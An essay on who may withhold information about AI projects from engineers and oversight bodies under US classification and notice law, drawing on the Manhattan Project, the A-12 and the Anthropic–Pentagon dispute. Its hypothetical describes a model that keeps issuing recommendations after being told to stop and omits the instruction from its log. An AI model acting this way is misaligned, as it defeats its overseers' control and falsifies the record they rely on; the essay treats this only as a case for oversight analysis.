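# Who may withhold information about AI projects from project teams and oversight bodies, and how they are held to account

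## What it means to withhold information from a team or an overseer

A withholding decision is a deliberate choice not to give some piece of information about a project to a person or body with a role in it. Governments have long made such decisions about weapons and intelligence operations. Governments and the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make them about those systems too. An official or executive may withhold what a model can do, how it failed in a test, or the fact that someone is already using it. Much of this secrecy is lawful, and some of it is plainly sensible. Whether a given decision was lawful or sensible depends a good deal on the powers of the person who made it and on who else knew.

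Suppose a US government department is adapting a commercial language model to sort intercepted messages and recommend which ones an analyst should examine. About forty engineers, half of them employed by the company that built the model, are testing it. They all believe it is a prototype, but an operational office has relied on it for nine weeks. In one test, the model keeps issuing recommendations after being told to stop, and omits the instruction from its log. That afternoon, the deputy secretary, the department's second most senior official, decides not to tell the engineers that the model is in operational use, because an adversary who found out could write messages to fool it. She also decides not to tell any committee of Congress about the test, because the result is preliminary and committees leak. She makes both decisions alone, without seeking approval or notifying anyone outside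 her own office.

Neither of her reasons is absurd, but the danger comes from the test result and the nine weeks together, and nobody outside the deputy secretary's office knows about both. The engineers know only about the test, so they will probably log the fault as something to fix before release. The operational office depends on the model but doesn't know that it did not stop when instructed, and Congress knows about neither the test nor the nine weeks.

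### Two audiences

The project team is the people who build, test or run the system. They work for the department or under contract to it, in a chain of command that runs up to officials like the deputy secretary. Whoever assigns the work also decides, within limits, what people must know to do it, so an engineer can legitimately know only part of the project.

An oversight body is outside that chain and has a duty to check the project. A legislative oversight committee is a group of legislators who review the work of agencies in one area of government, such as intelligence or the armed forces. An inspector general is an independent auditor and investigator who works inside a US government agency but answers to Congress as well as to the agency's head. Regulators, outside auditors and company boards do similar work elsewhere.

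The deputy secretary can restrict what information the engineers get because she is their superior. She has no such authority over the committee, whose job includes overseeing her. If she did, she would be choosing the evidence it uses to examine her.

American law reflects the difference in several places. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets the main rules on official secrecy, expressly does not override the National Security Act or section 119 of title 10 of the US Code, the statutes in which Congress secured its own right to notice of intelligence activities and restricted defence programmes. The U.S. Code's *Providing information to Congress* provides that nothing in its subchapter, which concerns the protection of national security information, counts as authority to withhold information from Congress or its committees. It governs only that subchapter.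 Under a 1996 provision, printed just before the U.S. Code's *Reports relating to certain special access programs and similar programs*, the nondisclosure agreements it covers must forbid the signer to pass on classified information without authorisation, but must also leave the signer free to disclose it to Congress.

Presidents have not always accepted that Congress stands in this separate position. During the 105th Congress (1997–98), executive officials reserved a right to keep classified information from legislators even where it might show misconduct. A member of the U.S. Senate's intelligence committee replied at a hearing that this claim contradicted almost two centuries of statute and case law. Both sides can cite the Supreme Court. *Congressional Access to Executive Branch Information* cites *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), in which the Court held that a legislature "cannot legislate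 wisely or effectively in the absence of information", and *United States v. Nixon* (1974), in which it gave a constitutional basis to a President's interest in confidentiality, to the extent that this interest relates to the effective discharge of presidential powers. The *Nixon* passage gives the deputy secretary little support, because it concerns the President's interest and she has not asked the President. At the least, she needs a separate legal basis for keeping the test result from a committee, since her power to restrict the engineers does not supply one.

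An overseer can also lose its outside position without any change in the law. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence is a federal AI testing body and an independent division of the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A body that reports this way may still be a good check on the companies whose models it tests, but it becomes a much weaker check on the White House.

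### The vocabulary of official secrecy

Classification is a government's formal determination that information needs protection from unauthorised disclosure. The American order sets three levels according to the harm a leak could reasonably cause: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The information must also fall into a listed category. Two of the categories, technological matters relating to national security and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, would cover much of what a government learns by testing an AI model. The classifier must be able to identify or describe the damage, and significant doubt about the need to classify counts against doing so. The order forbids classifying information for certain purposes, including hiding violations of law or administrative error and sparing an agency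 embarrassment. So the deputy secretary might properly classify the failed test because it reveals a weakness that an enemy could exploit, but not because it makes the department look careless.

Only an original classification authority may make the initial determination. This is an official whom the President, the Vice President, an agency head or another designated official has empowered in writing. Everyone else who stamps a document is copying an earlier determination onto new material, which the order calls derivative classification. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, from September 2026, Lauren Harper cites 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones for fiscal year 2017, or more than 800 derivative decisions for each original. The ratio is rough, because agencies' data were so poor that the government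 then stopped publishing totals, but it suggests that one official's decision can affect many documents. Harper also points out that, nuclear information aside, the system rests almost entirely on executive orders. A President can therefore rewrite most of it without a vote in Congress.

To read a classified file under the order, a person needs a favourable determination of eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know, so a security clearance alone is not enough. A person has a need to know when someone in the executive branch has determined that they require the information to perform or assist in a lawful government function. The deputy secretary would argue that engineers can test a model without knowing who uses it. An engineer could reasonably reply that nobody can judge how serious a fault is without knowing whether anyone depends on the system.

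Access to classified information can be restricted further through compartments and special access programmes. A compartment is a subdivision of classified information open only to people approved for it by name, who are said to be "read in" to it. A special access programme places stricter limits on a specific class of information than its classification level normally requires. Unless the President authorises someone else, only the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence, the heads of the State, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, and the principal deputy of each may create such a programme. The invented deputy secretary may well be among them, but she would still have to make a specific finding that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal access rules would not protect it.

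The intelligence community calls its special access programmes "controlled access programmes", according to *Controlled Access Programs*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Another text of the same directive, ODNI's *ICD 906*, defines the term as a top-level control system together with any compartment or sub-compartment beneath it. The definition excludes covert action and programmes that department secretaries create. Individual documents may carry further markings. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community* lists one that lets the originator control all onward distribution and another, clearly suited to commercial AI, for a contractor's proprietary information.

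The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs* requires notice to Congress before a controlled access programme begins, and defines the term by reference to that same directive "or successor directive". The executive branch therefore writes the definition that determines which programmes it must notify Congress about.

### Secrecy without classification

Much withholding involves no classified information. Privilege is a legal right to withhold certain communications, such as confidential advice to a President or a client's exchanges with a lawyer. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors lack it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A nondisclosure agreement is a contract in which the signer promises not to pass information on. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* describes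 a White House order of June 2026 that attaches nondisclosure and intellectual-property terms to all federal testing of companies' models. An institution can also choose not to publish information. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that a White House office declined to produce key documents about the government's voluntary testing scheme, despite an agreement in September with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

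The classification rules generally do not apply to these methods. A manager who leaves a memo unpublished does not have to identify any damage that disclosure would cause, sign the decision or set a date for the withholding to end.

### Four questions to ask of any withholding decision

The same four questions apply to a Top Secret programme and to an unpublished company memo. The American order is useful because it contains at least a partial answer to each question.

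1. Who had the power? Every delegation of original classification authority must be in writing and identify the official by name or position, and a classified document should normally show who classified it and why. Where an overseer has a legal right to the information, a general power to keep secrets is not enough: the official must be able to point to an exception to that right.

2. Who still knew? Even for special access programmes that are extraordinarily sensitive, the order lets an agency head narrow the access of the Information Security Oversight Office, the body in the National Archives that supervises classification, to its director alone. An agency that wants to refuse the office entirely, on the ground of exceptional risk, has 60 days to send the President a written justification. The number of outsiders who know can fall very low, but someone above or outside the agency should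 at least learn that it is refusing.

3. For how long? A classifier must set a date or event for release. Where no earlier date is possible the default is ten years, which the classifier can extend to twenty-five, with narrow exceptions for human sources and weapons of mass destruction. No information may remain classified indefinitely, and agency heads or their principal deputies must review each special access programme every year.

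4. Who can reverse it? People with authorised access to information may challenge its classification before an impartial official or panel, without retribution, and then appeal to an interagency panel. An agency head who loses there can go to the President, and the information stays classified in the meantime. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

The right of challenge belongs only to people who already hold the information, so an engineer who does not know that the model is in use cannot contest the secrecy of that fact. In the invented case, the deputy secretary may have had the power to restrict the team, but she does badly on the other three questions because nobody outside her control knows, she has set no end date, and only she can reverse the decision.

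### Accountability

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability narrowly enough to test against a case, whereas people often use the word loosely to praise openness or good conduct. In his definition, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a particular forum, such as a superior, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Nobody has to impose consequences, but they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely volunteering information. The forum also need not be the one that imposes them. Ombudsmen, audit offices and inspectors general usually cannot enforce their findings, but a parliament or Congress can act on those that reach it.

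On this definition, publication is not enough for accountability, and it seems not to be strictly necessary either. Bovens argues that transparency falls short because it need not involve scrutiny by anyone in particular. For secret projects, it matters more that publication may be unnecessary. An official can give her reasons privately to a few people with clearances, and if they can question her and act on what they hear, she has accounted for her decision even though the public has learned nothing. The need to protect a fact from adversaries is therefore a poor reason not to explain the decision to anyone.

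Withholding information can also stop the process before it starts, because a forum that has never heard of the matter cannot ask about it. In October 2026 Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on two committees of the House of Representatives, asked the White House for a closed-door briefing on the President's use of AI chatbots and on any past incidents that had raised concern. According to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, they said explicitly that public reports had prompted the request. The committee in the invented case has no public report to prompt it to ask.

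On paper, officials can be punished for excessive secrecy. Under the Obama administration's order, an official who knowingly, wilfully or negligently classifies information in breach of the rules can face the same sanctions as one who leaks, from a reprimand to removal. Harper evidently thinks this is not enough, since she wants Congress to add financial penalties for the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify.

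### What is different about AI projects

Private firms build the systems, and their staff often hold the knowledge needed to judge whether a model is safe. The June 2026 order leaves government access to new models voluntary and limits it to at most 30 days before release, as CyberScoop reports, and Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes developers working with officials to determine which models the scheme covers. Capabilities also change within months, so a committee that hears of a dangerous result half a year late may ask about a model that is no longer in use. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, tested four commercial chatbots in spring 2026, but its report is dated 16 October and became public only on 18 November, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). By then,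 OpenAI could reply that the auditors had tested an older version of ChatGPT, as Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings after ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok* (2026) reports.

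## Deciding what the project team is told

The deputy secretary withheld the fact from the engineers with a single decision, but under American rules this should take several. An official with the authority to classify the fact does so. If the ordinary access rules are too weak, an official with a different authority sets up a compartment. Someone then decides who has a need to know, and those people are read in and sign an agreement. No one person holds all these powers, and the deputy secretary probably lacks at least one.

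### From classification to read-in

Executive Order 13526 still governs the procedure. The director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) cited the order as the source of the classification rules when he issued new guidance in August 2026 (ISOO, *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, 2026).

The deputy secretary must first classify the information, which requires original classification authority at the level she wants to use. She must take training every year, including on how to avoid classifying too much, and she loses the authority if she skips it without a waiver. She must also write a short reason on the document, citing at least one of the order's categories. She can easily do this by citing "intelligence activities", because she is hiding the use of a tool that reads intercepted messages.

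The prohibitions are harder to apply because they depend on the official's purpose. The Obama administration's ban covers classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to avoid embarrassment, or to restrain competition. An embarrassing fact can still lawfully be secret if its release would also do some harm that the classifier can describe, and outsiders rarely have direct evidence of the classifier's motive. A reviewer has little evidence except the written reason, so a vague reason ought to count against the classifier. The clause on competition probably matters more for AI than it did for most weapons, since a supplier can lose its next contract because of a bad test result.

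An official may also classify a combination of individually harmless facts if together they reveal something that needs protection. The deputy secretary could plausibly say this of the failed test and the nine weeks of use, but that combination is what the engineers most need to know.

Her authority is weakest at the second step. Under the order, the principal deputies of several departments can create special access programmes, but only the Director of National Intelligence can create those that concern intelligence sources, methods and activities, unless they are military operational, strategic or tactical programmes. A tool that sorts intercepted messages looks like intelligence work, so unless she can fit it into the military exception, she has to ask the Director. At least one official outside her department then knows about the restriction and can refuse it.

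For ordinary classified material, whoever holds the information and is thinking of sharing it generally decides need to know, and the order does not name one official to do this. In a special access programme, a designated official approves people by name. The order also requires agency heads to make classified information accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to people who meet the conditions for access, though managers tend to treat need to know as a reason to refuse. A manager therefore has no good basis for refusing an engineer who has a clearance, has signed the agreement and cannot do the assigned job without the information.

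Reading someone in consists mostly of briefing her on what the programme protects and what the penalties are, then having her sign an agreement specific to the programme. This is in addition to the general nondisclosure agreement that every cleared person signs. From then on she cannot discuss the protected facts with colleagues who are not read in, which can be awkward in a team that shares code. For example, if one of the forty engineers learns that the model is in use, she may insist on rerunning a test without being able to tell the other thirty-nine why it matters.

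An engineer who has been read in can at least challenge the classification. ISOO reports that more than 1,200 appeals are waiting before the interagency appeals panel, over half of them because an agency missed a deadline. Many are requests from the public for old records, so the backlog is a poor guide to how fast an insider's challenge would move, but she can't count on a ruling while the model in question is still running. If she suspects wrongdoing, she can also complain to an inspector general or to Congress.

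The order's one quick exception lets an agency head or a designee disclose classified information to people not otherwise eligible for it, to meet an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. Someone must promptly tell the originator. If the model began to endanger people, the department could brief the company's uncleared engineers the same day.

### Classifying a private laboratory's work

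Half of the forty engineers work for the company that built the model, and the company also does its own research. Under the order, an official can classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if government staff or people working for the government produced it. The department can therefore classify what the company's engineers find while they adapt the model under contract. It can probably also classify its own test results on a commercial product, even if the product stays on sale. The order does not let the department classify a training method that the company's researchers discover with the company's own money. It also forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security.

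A contractor, licensee or grantee who produces something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

Two statutes apply more broadly to private work. One is the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that goes into them, and the use of that material to produce energy. The Act calls this information Restricted Data. Lawyers call it "born secret", because it is restricted from the moment it exists, whoever produced it and whether or not an official has reviewed it. The Act does not cover a better way of training language models, but an AI company that tests whether its model can help to design a nuclear weapon could generate Restricted Data on its own servers.

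Under the Invention Secrecy Act, defence agencies may inspect patent applications. If one of them concludes that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner of Patents must order the invention kept secret. An order lasts for up to a year in peacetime, and the government can renew it. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. The process starts only when someone applies for a patent, so a laboratory that keeps its methods as trade secrets never triggers it.

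Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think Congress would need a new statute to go further and let officials classify AI research in general, and that such a law would run into the First Amendment. Academic research is protected speech, and commercial research probably is too, though perhaps more weakly. A law that stops researchers from publishing is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher raise these obstacles even though they regard classifying AI research as sound policy.

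Mark and Scher offer the Atomic Energy Act as the nearest precedent, but courts have barely tested it. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case months later, after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on whether information can be born secret. The software cases do not settle much either. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program, persuaded a district court that export licensing restrained his speech, but Mark and Scher note that the litigation left no binding precedent. They expect the law to protect model algorithms as speech, but not model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If that is right, the government would find it easier to stop a company from releasing a model than to stop its researchers from explaining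 how they made it.

Contracts avoid most of these difficulties. A company and its staff accept secrecy as a condition of government work. In practice, this is how officials get power over what private engineers may learn and repeat.

### The Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves ran the American atomic bomb programme on a rule he set out in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962). Each person was to know everything needed for his own job and nothing more. Groves wanted to keep the work from the Germans and, as far as possible, the Russians, and to preserve surprise when the bomb was first used. He also thought the rule made people more efficient by keeping them at their own work.

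His position has some merit. Physicists began keeping secrets before the Army did, and Mark and Scher cite a case in which this seems to have mattered a good deal. American researchers withheld a measurement indicating that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. That secret was kept from outsiders, so it is limited evidence about keeping secrets within a team. Soviet spying is more relevant. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall both passed on information from Los Alamos, the laboratory where the scientists had won the most freedom to talk to one another.

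The best-known evidence against the rule comes from *Los Alamos from Below*, a 1975 talk by Richard Feynman, who had been a young physicist at Los Alamos. Most of the staff at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project separated uranium, did not know what the material was for. When the physicist Emilio Segrè visited, he found workers moving a large container of uranium solution. They expected to handle the purified product in the same way. According to Feynman, the Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb required and had reasoned that the plant would never hold that much in one place. It did not know that a dangerous chain reaction needs far less uranium in water, which slows neutrons down.

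Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, sent Feynman to Oak Ridge to say that the laboratory would take no responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff there were fully informed. By Feynman's account, the officer in charge thought about it for a few minutes and agreed.

Nobody at Oak Ridge had broken Groves's rule as he stated it, since the rule allowed people whatever information their jobs required. But the officers who decided what to tell the staff did not know enough physics to recognize what they needed. The officers had considered the danger but miscalculated it.

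In Feynman's other story, a group of young soldiers at Los Alamos, whom the Army had selected for technical ability, ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then got permission for Feynman to give them a lecture about the bomb, and they finished nine problems in the next three months, nine times the earlier rate. Feynman gave most of the credit to the lecture. But he had also just taken over the group from a supervisor who had lost interest in running it, and the group started working on more than one problem at a time. These causes are hard to separate, because the soldiers may have thought of better methods as a result of understanding the work.

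Both stories are Feynman's own recollections, told thirty years later, and he liked a good story. I would not rely on the factor of nine. The Oak Ridge account is more useful because it does not depend on his memory for numbers. It describes a safety rule that was based on only part of the physics, when no one on site knew the rest.

Congress knew even less than the staff about the Manhattan Project, which cost about two billion dollars. According to the Army's official history, Vincent Jones's *Manhattan* (1985), the War Department briefed seven members of Congress in 1944: the leaders of the two chambers and two senators who handled military appropriations. A few more members learned of the project in 1945.

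### The A-12

The Manhattan Project's defenders can argue that its secrecy worked because the project produced a bomb. The Navy ran the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft for carriers, as a special access programme, but the aircraft never flew. General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas had won the fixed-price development contract, worth about $4.8 billion, in 1988.

In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the aircraft's development was on track. About five weeks later the contractors told the Navy that they would miss the schedule and exceed the contract's price ceiling by more than they could absorb. The Secretary of the Navy ordered an inquiry by Chester Paul Beach, a senior Navy lawyer, who reported that November.

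Beach found that the contractors' own cost reports had shown serious trouble well before Cheney spoke. The programme manager had analysis pointing to larger overruns but reported something close to the best case to superiors. Access restrictions made the problem worse by leaving fewer of the people who would normally check such figures. But Beach put much of the blame on what he called an abiding cultural problem, in which officials who wanted a programme to survive had strong reasons not to report bad news to their superiors. The Navy disciplined the officers responsible, and the Pentagon's acquisition chief resigned. Cheney cancelled the aircraft in January 1991, complaining that nobody could tell him what it would cost to finish.

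Secrecy excluded several of the people who might have noticed the A-12's problems in time, and it left the Secretary relying on a chain of officials who each had a reason to sound optimistic. It did not create those problems; open programmes run late and over budget too, and their managers also make the figures look better than they are.

The A-12 contractors' own complaint has had less attention. They said the government had learned a great deal about building stealth aircraft from earlier secret programmes and had not shared it with them. If so, they were trying to solve problems that other people with clearances had already solved. The Navy wanted about $1.35 billion back, and the litigation lasted two decades. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the contractors' defence could not be tried without exposing state secrets, and it left both sides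 where they had stood on the day they sued. Nobody has established in court what the team was not told, or whether it would have helped.

### Suppliers who cannot see how their models are used

A company that supplies a finished AI model may know less than the A-12's contractors did. The best evidence so far comes from the dispute between Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. According to Anthropic's *Complaint* (2026), Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the department's classified systems when the dispute reached court.

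The undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) show that the supplier sees little of what the department does with its model. Once Anthropic delivers the model to the department or a prime contractor, it cannot read the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitor on the government version gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores. The department and outside cloud providers test each new model with prompts that imitate real tasks. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, and it responds to whatever feedback the department chooses to give. These limits applied despite the company having obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

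Anthropic's terms of use forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, so the company could not directly check whether the department followed them.

The dispute was about those two limits. From autumn 2025 the department wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these. In February and March 2026 the President told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk. The two sides mainly disagreed about who may set conditions on use, rather than about a supplier's right to be told about it.

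The department justified the designation with a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. One of his grounds was that Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active military operations. He later explained that this referred to a comment an unnamed executive had made to another of the department's software vendors. It is unclear from the record whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the task or objected to the task itself. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already told the department that the company had no objection. Other suppliers will have read the memo, so an engineer who knows that a model handles some input badly now has a reason to hesitate before asking whether anyone is using the model on that input.

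The courts have split, partly because the department relied on two statutes. In August Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to block tasks the department considered authorised (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), but Morse thinks a rehearing is likely (*The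 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The military's case for keeping a supplier at a distance is mostly about control. After one ruling, the acting Attorney General, Todd Blanche, said in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the Commander-in-Chief and the department, "not a tech company". *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the pro-administration America First Policy Institute, objects to the uncertainty when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses of something a mission depends on. A supplier that hears about each operation has a practical opportunity to object, perhaps at the worst moment. Michael said that Anthropic had wanted the department to call it in real time for any exception to its limits, which no commander would welcome. The military also has a secrecy argument,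 because every company employee who knows about an operation is one more person who could reveal it.

This seems to me a good argument against telling a supplier which operations its model serves, and a better one against letting it approve them. It is a much weaker argument against telling the supplier how the model has failed. In a January 2026 email, Amodei said that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The department can reply that it tests the models itself, and Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic makes the same point in its own defence. But a tester has to know what to look for, and the officers at Oak Ridge didn't when they checked whether the plant was safe.

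More suppliers will probably end up in this position. A June 2026 presidential memorandum calls for deeper partnerships between national security agencies and AI companies, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### What the team must be told

The order defines need to know in terms of what a person requires to perform a lawful function, which suggests a test. For each fact she wants to withhold, the decider should ask whether knowing it would change how the people concerned do their work in a way that affects its safety or legality. If it would, she has to tell them, change the task so that the fact no longer matters, or give the task to people who are allowed to know.

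She should answer that question with someone who understands the technology and has access to information about both its use and its faults. If no such person can be found, that is a sign that the compartments are too tight.

| What the team must know | What tends to go wrong otherwise | What can usually stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| The hazards of what they handle | They guard against the wrong danger, as at Oak Ridge | The purpose of the programme |
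| Whether anyone relies on the system, and for how serious a decision | They treat a live fault as something to fix later | Who the users are and whom they target |
| How the system has failed elsewhere | They approve it, or spend months on a problem that others have solved | The operation in which it failed |
| The legal limits on the data and on the use | They build something unlawful without knowing it | The identities of sources and targets |
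| Real costs and delays, for those who report on them | Senior officials rely on a best case, as with the A-12 | Most technical detail |

The purpose of a project may be withheld from the team. People who know what their work is for may well do it faster, as Feynman's soldiers did at Los Alamos, and a sensible manager will tell them when she can, but many can do a job safely and lawfully without knowing. They do need to know how the law applies to their work. If the intercepted messages include Americans' messages, the engineers who write the filters need to know that, because a superior's assurance that everything is legal doesn't tell them what the filters must do. The officials who ran the President's Surveillance Program, the secret interception programme that began in 2001, withheld access even from most of the government's own lawyers.

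Under this test, the deputy secretary has to tell the engineers that analysts are now relying on the model, but she doesn't have to say which office uses it or whose messages it reads. If some of the company's engineers cannot be cleared to know even that much, she can tell the cleared engineers who lead the testing and give them the power to stop the system. The operational office needs the test result more urgently than the engineers need to know about the model's use. Her worry that an adversary might write messages to fool the model is a good reason to keep all of this from the public, but not from the engineers, who are best placed to make the model harder to fool.

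## Notifying Congress of a secret programme or operation

The deputy secretary also decided not to tell any committee of Congress about the failed test. Whether the law allowed this depends partly on which agency runs the project, because Congress has written a separate notice rule for each of five groups of agencies. It has written other rules for operations, where how the law classifies the activity can matter more than which agency carries it out.

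None of these rules gives Congress a veto. Under the U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions*, the President must keep the two intelligence committees fully and currently informed, including about significant activities he expects to begin, but he doesn't need their approval to go ahead. Notice gives legislators a chance to object, and sometimes a month to do so.

### Five homes for a secret programme

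Congress wrote the Defense Department's rule in 1987, and much of its wording reappears in three of the other four. Under *Special access programs* (section 119 of title 10 of the U.S. Code), the department cannot start a special access programme until 30 days after the defence committees receive notice of it. These are the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of each chamber, plus the defence subcommittee of each Appropriations committee. By 1 February each year, the Secretary of Defense must also send them a report on new programmes that justifies the restricted status, estimates the cost and identifies existing programmes with similar technology or a similar mission. A committee with that list can ask whether the teams on similar programmes have been allowed to talk to each other, which the A-12's contractors said had not happened. Another report, due by 1 March, covers the costs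 and milestones of every programme.

The Secretary may leave information out of these reports, case by case, if including it would harm national security. He must then give the information and his justification to the chair and the ranking minority member of each defence committee. A programme handled this way is called a waived programme. The six defence committees and subcommittees have 12 such posts between them, but one person can hold two. Senator Richard Shelby, for example, for a time chaired both the Senate Appropriations Committee and its defence subcommittee.

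The waiver applies only to the contents of reports. The duty to notify the committees and wait 30 days is in a different subsection, and Congress gave the Secretary no power to waive it. On a plain reading, the full committees must therefore be told that a programme exists even when only their leaders may learn what it does.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, has more freedom. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of special access programs*, section 2426 of title 50, requires a yearly report from its Administrator much like the Pentagon's. But in FindLaw's text, current as of January 2024, the Administrator can also waive the advance notice and the 30-day wait if complying would harm national security. The chairs and ranking members of the congressional defence committees must still get the information and the reasons for the waiver,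 but the section sets no deadline for telling them. "Congressional defence committees" normally means only the four full committees, so as few as eight people may be told. The section would probably cover an AI model used to help assess warheads.

Under section 3091a of title 50 of the U.S. Code, the head of an intelligence agency must notify both intelligence committees, both Appropriations committees and the four party leaders in Congress before setting up a controlled access programme, or a new compartment or sub-compartment inside one. Section 119 has no such rule for compartments, so the Pentagon could arguably add an AI tool to an existing special access programme without a new notice, whereas an intelligence agency would have to give notice if it created a sub-compartment for the tool. Section 3091a does not require the agency to wait after giving notice, and it contains no waiver.

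Congress tightened the intelligence rule in December 2024. Agencies may not spend money from the National Intelligence Program, the main intelligence budget, on a new controlled access programme or compartment until they have notified Congress. They must also notify Congress before moving a capability out of a controlled access programme, unless they need to do so to deal with an urgent counterintelligence problem or to keep access during a reorganisation. Without the second rule, an agency could tell Congress about a model and then move it without the committees knowing. The Director of National Intelligence must brief the committees and leaders on every programme at least twice a year, and whenever one of them asks. Congress passed another intelligence act in December 2025, so anyone relying on the section should check for later changes.

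Section 3348 of the U.S. Code applies to other departments that run special access programmes, such as the State Department. Before starting a programme, they must notify the congressional leadership, the committees that authorise and fund the department, and the main oversight committee of each chamber, then wait 30 days. A department head can waive the requirement to include information in a report, but must then give that information to all the same committees.

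The last rule dates from 2022 and is meant to cover programmes that the others miss. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law*, section 3348a, applies to special access programmes and "any similar sensitive program", including one that the President orders, so it would apply to a secret AI project run from the White House. The head of the office concerned must notify the four party leaders and wait 30 days, and must brief them before spending anything. The section has no waiver clause.

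Section 3348a may still leave a gap, because its definition of a programme covers the whole government but its duties fall only on offices outside the Defense Department, the nuclear security agency, the intelligence agencies and the departments under section 3348. If the President told the Pentagon to run a sensitive AI project without designating it a special access programme, the wording would let the department argue that neither section 119 nor section 3348a applied. A court might reject that argument, because Congress plainly wanted to cover programmes begun at the President's direction.

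### One project notified on 1 February 2027

Suppose an official notifies Congress of a new AI project on Monday 1 February 2027, and legislators receive the notice that day. Where a 30-day wait applies, the thirtieth day is 3 March, so the earliest safe start date is 4 March. The table covers the same project in each home, and adds covert action, which has its own procedure.

| Where the project sits | Earliest start in 2027 | Smallest audience in Congress for the details |
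|---|---|---|
| Defense Department, as a waived programme | 4 March | 12 posts |
| Nuclear security | 4 March, or 1 February if the Administrator waives the wait | 8 posts, if the Administrator uses the waiver |
| Intelligence agency | 1 February, once the notice has arrived | The four party leaders and four full committees |
| Another department | 4 March | The leadership and several full committees |
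| White House office, or anything else left over | 4 March, with no spending before a briefing | 4 leaders |
| Covert action | 1 February, once the President has signed a finding and reported it | 8, the Gang of Eight |

The intelligence agency could start a month before the Pentagon but would have to tell far more people, since the four committees have well over a hundred members between them. All of those members are entitled to notice, though surely not all of them read it.

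A programme run by a White House office is reported to the fewest legislators, the four leaders of the chambers. They may be the least suited of these groups to judge an AI project, because they run the chambers and have no committee of specialists working for them on the subject. A President who wanted few legislators to know about a project could therefore benefit from running it from the White House instead of through a department, but would have to accept the 30-day wait.

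### Hearing about failures

Under the programme rules, Congress learns that a project exists, but much less about how it is going. The rules don't specify what the notice that starts the 30-day waiting period must contain. The annual reports must cover costs and milestones, but need not cover test failures. A department could describe an AI project in one sentence, begin work a month later and report its cost the next year without mentioning that the model had failed to stop when instructed.

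The deputy secretary is in a weaker position because her model sorts intercepted messages, which makes the project an intelligence activity. The U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* requires the head of any department involved in such activities to keep the intelligence committees informed of them, including "any significant intelligence failure". The department head must report a failure in writing, giving the facts and explaining why they matter.

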